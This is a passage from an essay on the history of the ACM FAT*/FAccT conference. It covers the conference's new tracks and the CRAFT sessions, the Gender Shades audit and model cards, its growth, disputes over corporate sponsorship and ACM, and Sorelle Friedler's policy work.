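Selbst and colleagues agreed with him that the choice of a definition is political, and they warned researchers against listening only to groups that already had access to them. They wrote much less about profit, and their main example was again government software. Benthall came to Atlanta and presented a paper he had written with Bruce Haynes on racial categories in machine learning.

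### New tracks and CRAFT in Barcelona

The third conference met in Barcelona from 27 to 30 January 2020, with Mireille Hildebrandt and Carlos Castillo as general chairs. The previous June, Ganesh (2019) had told internet researchers in *Look out for the FAT*2020 CfP* that the conference was "evolving in response to critical scholarship". She was on the committee for the new social sciences and humanities track, so her statement is good evidence that the organizers were responding to critics, although she did not name Benthall or anyone else.

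In 2018, law, policy and social science had shared one of six topics. For 2020, ACM FAT* put computer science into a single track and created four others, for law, for social sciences and humanities, for practice and experience, and for education. Reviewers from a paper's own track read it first, and only papers they liked went to a reviewer from another track. That reviewer could therefore raise objections but could not rescue a paper the specialists disliked.

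In ACM FAT* (2020), the general chairs still described the program as "centered on computer science", but it included papers of the kind Benthall had found missing. One group audited how YouTube might lead viewers toward radical content. According to Shin (2020), in *Critiquing and rethinking at ACM FAT 2020*, Anne Washington and Rachel Kuo studied companies' ethics codes and found that the codes treated consumers as if they were all of society. The program also included Ben Green's "The False Promise of Risk Assessments".

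The organizers of ACM FAT* also started CRAFT, short for Critiquing and Rethinking Accountability, Fairness and Transparency, for people whose criticism did not fit into a research paper. They modeled it on a workshop at the machine learning conference NeurIPS and invited panels, debates and workshops. The sessions ran on two afternoons of the main program. One was a panel on when not to build a system at all, the question raised by the solutionism trap. Another dealt with disability, and a third used Black feminist thought and poetry.

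Shin, who had attended all three conferences, liked the new tracks and enjoyed CRAFT very much, because the usual talks allowed so little conversation. The research talks now allowed even less than before. Speakers had eight minutes each, and some of the computer scientists spent theirs on slides full of equations. Shin also wanted more time for questions at the closing town hall, where the organizers had set aside an hour for trends and blind spots in the research.

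CRAFT's co-chairs, Seeta Peña Gangadharan and Seda Gürses, were more critical of it. In a retrospective, they wrote that many sessions had been oversubscribed. But only 2 of the 52 proposals came from computer scientists, although computer scientists and engineers made up 12 of the 43 reviewers. If CRAFT was meant to make technical researchers question their own methods, most of them left that work to others.

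Companies were better represented than advocacy groups, with organizers from industry on eighteen proposals and organizers from advocacy groups on six. Researchers with corporate backing ran some of the sessions on where to draw red lines. Shin wanted more industry people at the conference, particularly from the firms that researchers criticized, so that they could answer for their work. Gangadharan and Gürses worried that companies were taking over the criticism as well. They also objected that the conference, which depended mostly on corporate sponsors, made people from outside universities apply individually for help with costs, which they called close to "a policy of containment".

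Their account suggests that the conference partly answered Benthall's criticism. Scholars who doubted the mathematical approach now had their own reviewers and a place in the main program. But his point about corporate power still stood, since Gangadharan and Gürses thought CRAFT had barely begun to discuss it. They ended by asking whether CRAFT should continue or whether the main call for papers should take over its aims. The 2021 call, which Ekstrand circulated, welcomed "critical approaches that investigate core assumptions", but CRAFT also continued and was still on the program in 2026.

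Friedler's paper in Barcelona, written with Dylan Slack and Emile Givental, covered the technical problem of training fair programs on very little data. She may have had a say in the new tracks and CRAFT through the Executive Committee, but there is no evidence connecting her personally with either.

### From FAT* to FAccT

The organizers announced in Atlanta that the conference would change its name, and they repeated this in the 2020 call for papers without giving a reason. They also put a clause in the bylaws that let the Executive Committee insert the new name without the usual vote on amendments.

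The conference recorded the name change in its bylaws and strategic plan on 25 January 2020, two days before the Barcelona meeting opened, but its website places the change immediately after the meeting. Most likely the committee updated the documents first and the conference began using the name afterwards. The meeting itself went ahead as FAT*, and galyona (2020), in *My highlights from ACM FAT* 2020*, wrote after returning that the conference would "from now on be known as FAccT".

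No official reason for the change is on record. The full name still consisted of fairness, accountability and transparency, so the objection was presumably to the abbreviation, perhaps because "fat" is an unfortunate word for a conference about discrimination to use. The conference did not add Benthall's J.

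## The conference's influence on algorithmic accountability

Papers from the first two meetings changed what some technology companies did. At the first, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru presented *Gender Shades* (2018), a test of commercial software that analyzes faces. At the second, Margaret Mitchell and eight colleagues, including Gebru, presented *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), which proposed a standard information sheet for machine learning models. These papers are the best evidence for the conference's influence, though companies may have been responding to the research itself rather than to its presentation at the conference.

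### Gender Shades

Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, and Gebru, then at Microsoft Research, studied software that classifies the person in a photo as a man or a woman. Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company behind Face++ offered such software as an online service, so the researchers could submit photos and count the mistakes without asking permission.

"Gender Shades" used new photos because about 80 percent or more of the people in two existing test collections had light skin. The study collected pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden, and labeled each by gender and by skin type, using a six-point scale from dermatology. It then compared results for each combination of gender and skin type, because software can do tolerably well on women overall and on darker-skinned people overall and still fail badly on darker-skinned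 women.

| Company | Errors, all faces | Lighter-skinned men | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned women, 2018 retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |

Buolamwini and Gebru sent their results to the companies before publishing them, and IBM and Microsoft announced improved versions within months. The last column comes from *Actionable Auditing* (2019), in which Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test and found that all three companies had sharply reduced their errors on darker-skinned women. They also tested two companies that the first study had left out. Amazon's software misclassified 31.4 percent of the darker-skinned women, and software from Kairos, a smaller firm, misclassified 22.5 percent.

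The companies that the researchers had named improved much more than the ones they had not, which is unusually good evidence that the audit worked. The researchers did not choose the companies at random, however, so the comparison is not an experiment. The retest also used the same photos, so it can't show how much the software improved on other faces. Benthall saw in New York that some people in the audience did not want face analysis to get better at all.

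The conference probably mattered less than the audit. Buolamwini had already written a version of the audit as her master's thesis in 2017, and *The New York Times* reported the results two weeks before the New York meeting. Raji and Buolamwini presented the follow-up at a different conference, on AI, ethics and society. But FAT* peer-reviewed and formally published the first audit, which made it harder for companies to dismiss. Its call for papers also listed audits as a topic, whereas reviewers at a computer vision conference might have objected that the paper had no new algorithm.

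Friedler's contribution is clearest on that topic. She and Wilson wrote the call for papers, ran the review process and edited the PMLR proceedings that include the paper. She did not work on the study, and her program committee gave its two awards to other papers.

### Model cards

Mitchell and her colleagues, most of them at Google, wanted developers to publish a short document, called a model card, with every model. The card covers what the model is for, which uses its developers advise against, what data they used and how well it performs. Mitchell and her colleagues asked for separate results for different groups and combinations of groups, so a developer who fills in the card properly has to run a small version of the *Gender Shades* audit on her own product.

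Model cards are now routine. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, uses them as description pages, and the large AI companies release model cards or longer "system cards" with new models. Many cards are thin, however, and lack much of the self-examination the format was supposed to require. In *What's documented in AI?* (2024), Weixin Liang and colleagues analyzed about 32,000 cards on Hugging Face and found that developers were most likely to fill in the section on training and least likely to fill in those on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation.

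Friedler was on the Executive Committee when the conference published the proposal, but she has no known connection to the paper. The social impact statement she had written earlier with Diakopoulos and others was a similar effort, but it has had much less visible influence.

### Four years of papers

In *Four Years of FAccT* (2022), Laufer, Jain and colleagues examined all 224 conference papers from 2018 to 2021, sorting them by topic and method and tracing who cited whom. Fairness came up in 69 percent of the papers, and accountability and transparency in 26 percent each; a paper could count under several topics. Most of the work on accountability proposed auditing tools or industry standards, and researchers wrote little about regulation or its enforcement.

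The papers also relied heavily on a few familiar data sets. Of the 75 papers that used ready-made data, 14 used the same census-based data on adult incomes and 13 used the COMPAS data on criminal defendants. Only 23 of the 224 papers collected original data.

Laufer and colleagues then emailed a survey to 918 authors, reviewers and organizers, and 60 replied. On a five-point scale, respondents gave the conference 3.95 for exposing its members to ideas from other disciplines, but only 3.11 for how mixing disciplines had affected peer review. They thought its work on criminal justice and hiring had the most effect on society, and its work on education and online advertising the least.

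Their complaints varied. Some said that researchers talked mostly to each other, made small improvements to technologies they ought to question, and assumed that everyone shared American values. Others said that colleagues spoke of engineers with "true disdain" or preferred complaining to doing anything. Several worried about the influence of technology companies.

The survey's response rate was 6.5 percent, so its answers can't establish how common any opinion was. The sample was also lopsided. Three-quarters of respondents had a technical background, and of the 54 who described their politics, none chose conservative or libertarian. The count of papers is much firmer evidence, and it suggests that the conference had done more to develop ways of measuring unfairness than ways of holding anyone accountable for it.

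### A much larger conference

The program has grown from 17 papers in 2018 to hundreds a year. According to FAccT (2025), submissions rose from 725 in 2024 to 812 for the 2025 meeting in Athens, and the program chairs accepted 218, or 26.8 percent. For the 2026 meeting in Montréal, the chairs accepted 325 of 985 submissions, or 33 percent.

The conference now publishes far more papers, but in-person attendance seems to have grown only slightly. ACM's *World's Leading AI Ethics Experts Gather in Athens* (2025) put the expected turnout at more than 500 people, compared with more than 450 at the first conference. Both figures are forecasts, and people could also watch the Athens sessions online.

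Growth has strained the system that Friedler and Wilson set up. The 2025 chairs sorted papers into six topics, but more than half of the submissions fell under "evaluations and evaluation practices", so that label did little to help them choose reviewers. Reviewers did not reach a clear consensus on 150 papers, and at least one chair read the reviews and discussion for each. Reviewers and area chairs raised ethical concerns about 45 papers, most often because the authors had studied people without mentioning an ethics board.

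Few authors now use the non-archival option. From 2018 to 2021, 38 of 224 papers, or 17 percent, appeared only as abstracts. In 2025, 11 of 218 did, or 5 percent. The decline could mean that scholars outside computing have come to value conference publications, or that fewer scholars who don't value them are submitting papers.

In 2026 the chairs borrowed a practice from journals and let authors revise promising papers before a final decision. By FAccT's count, two-thirds of the accepted papers had gone through this revision. Some authors were annoyed that their papers were rejected even after they made every change the reviewers asked for. Reviewers also had to deal with papers they suspected a language model had partly written.

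### Company money

The conference's most public dispute with a sponsor involved Gebru and Mitchell, the researchers who had made it well known. By 2020, they were leading a team on AI ethics at Google. That December, Gebru left after Google objected to a paper she had co-written on the dangers of large language models. (She said Google fired her, and Google said it accepted her resignation.) Google fired Mitchell in February 2021. In March, FAccT published the disputed paper and suspended Google's sponsorship. FAccT's *Statement Regarding Sponsorship and Financial Support* shows that one of its two sponsorship chairs worked at Google, which put the organizers in an awkward position.

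In *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) argued that the problem went well beyond Google. They pointed out that company-funded studies in medicine can be rigorous and still favor the company, depending on which results get published and how researchers interpret them. They thought technology companies used FAccT to look ethical, and that the conference gave company-funded work the same authority as work that criticized companies.

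Their main example was a 2021 paper on Pymetrics, a firm whose software scores job applicants. Christo Wilson, who had chaired the first program committee with Friedler, led the audit. Pymetrics paid his university team and set the scope, and four of the eight authors worked for the company, including its chief executive. The paper reported that the software satisfied the 80 percent rule. Pymetrics then advertised its product as "independently audited".

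Wilson and his coauthors had disclosed all this in the published paper and said that the company did not alter the audit's methods or results. By cooperating with Pymetrics, they had gained access to source code that an outsider could never get. But the 80 percent rule is a low bar, as Friedler and her coauthors had explained in Atlanta. Customers who read "independently audited" also would not guess that the chief executive had coauthored the paper. Double-blind review made matters worse by hiding from reviewers who had written it. The following year, FAccT began asking authors for more detailed funding disclosures.

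Young and colleagues proposed a public registry of research funding across ACM and a much larger role for activists, perhaps as a majority of attendees. One audit can't show that company money skews the program as a whole, and there are counterexamples. Gebru worked for Microsoft when she reported that its software failed on darker-skinned women, and model cards came mostly from Google employees. But what later happened to Gebru and Mitchell suggests that the freedom to do such work can depend on what an employer will tolerate.

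### Who pays, and who decides

The Executive Committee asked Solon Barocas and Mireille Hildebrandt to review the sponsorship rules and to consider taking money only from foundations. *FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review* (Barocas and Hildebrandt, 2023) includes the 2022 budget, which shows why relying on foundations alone would be difficult. The conference spent $786,500. Registration fees brought in $187,000, sponsors gave $365,000, and a one-time ACM gift covered most of the rest. Companies supplied 71 percent of the sponsorship money.

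Without sponsors, registration fees would not have covered the conference's basic costs. Barocas and Hildebrandt put the shortfall at nearly $200,000, although the items they list total $336,500, which would make the shortfall about $150,000. The conference also spent $270,000 on travel and accessibility grants, a community keynote and support for scholars from underrepresented groups. Cutting company money could therefore exclude the people critics wanted to bring in. Relying on foundations would also raise problems, because many invest in the same companies, and a conference that applies for their grants may take money away from advocacy groups.

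In 2022 the Steering Committee voted to refuse money from Google and Meta. It accepted $75,000 from DeepMind, which has the same parent company as Google. Barocas and Hildebrandt conceded that such votes may simply punish companies that have had bad press recently. They also found that 18 of the 72 Steering Committee members had ties to companies that often sponsor the conference, seven of them to Microsoft. Barocas, who also worked at Microsoft, declared his own conflict of interest.

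FAccT's Steering Committee wrote several of the 22 recommendations into the bylaws in October 2023. Under the amended rules, Steering Committee members must disclose their employers, funding and financial interests, as Executive Committee members already had to. Nobody may join the Executive Committee if a colleague from the same institution is on it, and nobody from a for-profit company may join if another member already works for one. The conference should publish what each sponsor gives and aim to get no more than 20 percent of its sponsorship from any one of them.

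The limit on contributions is weak. In 2022 the four biggest sponsors each gave 20.5 percent, so the limit would have changed almost nothing, and five companies could supply all the money without exceeding it. The bylaws also leave out two of the stronger proposals, a quota for industry funding and a cap on Steering Committee members from one organization. FAccT's *Sponsorship Policy* gives sponsors no say over papers or speakers, but a $75,000 sponsor gets its logo on display, up to eight free registrations and the contact details of attendees who agree to share them.

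By 2025, ACM was listing Meta among the sponsors again, along with Amazon, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI, Sony and TikTok. That summer, Dudy, Simson and Long polled 128 members of the community for *Taking Stock at FAccT* (2026) and found no agreement on how much company money was acceptable. But 72 percent opposed ending financial support for attendees as a way to rely less on sponsors, and only 3 percent favored it. The sample was small and self-selected, but most respondents evidently cared more about keeping that support than about removing the sponsors.

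### The Gaza statement

The conference's leaders backed down most visibly under pressure from ACM, not from a sponsor. By FAccT's account, the Executive Committee received a request in April 2024 for a statement on Gaza, and on 24 May it issued one on AI in warfare. Four days later, after complaints, it withdrew that statement, apologized and called for an end to the Israeli invasion. ACM told the committee that ACM conferences could not make such statements. In July, ACM's chief executive said the society would not approve the 2025 meeting until the text came down.

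The committee took the statement down with the Steering Committee's approval, but it objected that ACM had apparently adopted its policy only that April, without telling the conference, and had extended it to individual conferences in June, after the statement came out. It also saw some evidence that ACM was reacting to the statement's opinion and not just to a breach of procedure. The two committees planned to discuss leaving ACM or finding another legal backer, but the conference was still under ACM in 2026. Independence had been a goal of the strategic plan since 2019, but the need to hold the conference took priority.

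In 2023, FAccT's Executive Committee published a statement urging policymakers to base AI rules on existing research. "We already have tools to help build a safer technological future", the committee wrote. More than 250 people signed the statement, including Friedler, Buolamwini and Gebru.

### Friedler in Washington

As assistant director for data and democracy at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, Friedler worked on the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which the office published in October 2022. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, her coauthor since the disparate impact paper, also worked on it at the office.

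The Blueprint sets out five protections: safe and effective systems, freedom from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and access to a human alternative. Some of its detailed advice closely resembles Friedler's research. It tells designers to check whether other data can stand in for race or sex, the problem she and her colleagues addressed in 2014 with their test for disparate impact. It also warns that data derived from a system's earlier outputs can create feedback loops, as in the policing paper she presented at the first conference.

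The resemblance makes it likely that her research shaped those passages, but the office did not name individual authors, and other people had studied both problems. The resemblance is also better evidence of Friedler's influence than of the conference's, because she published the disparate impact test at KDD in 2015, more than two years before the first FAT* meeting.

The Blueprint was not binding, but President Biden cited it in his 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Friedler has also chaired ACM's US Technology Policy Committee, which advises American policymakers. FAccT lists three policy chairs among its organizers for 2026, including Venkatasubramanian.
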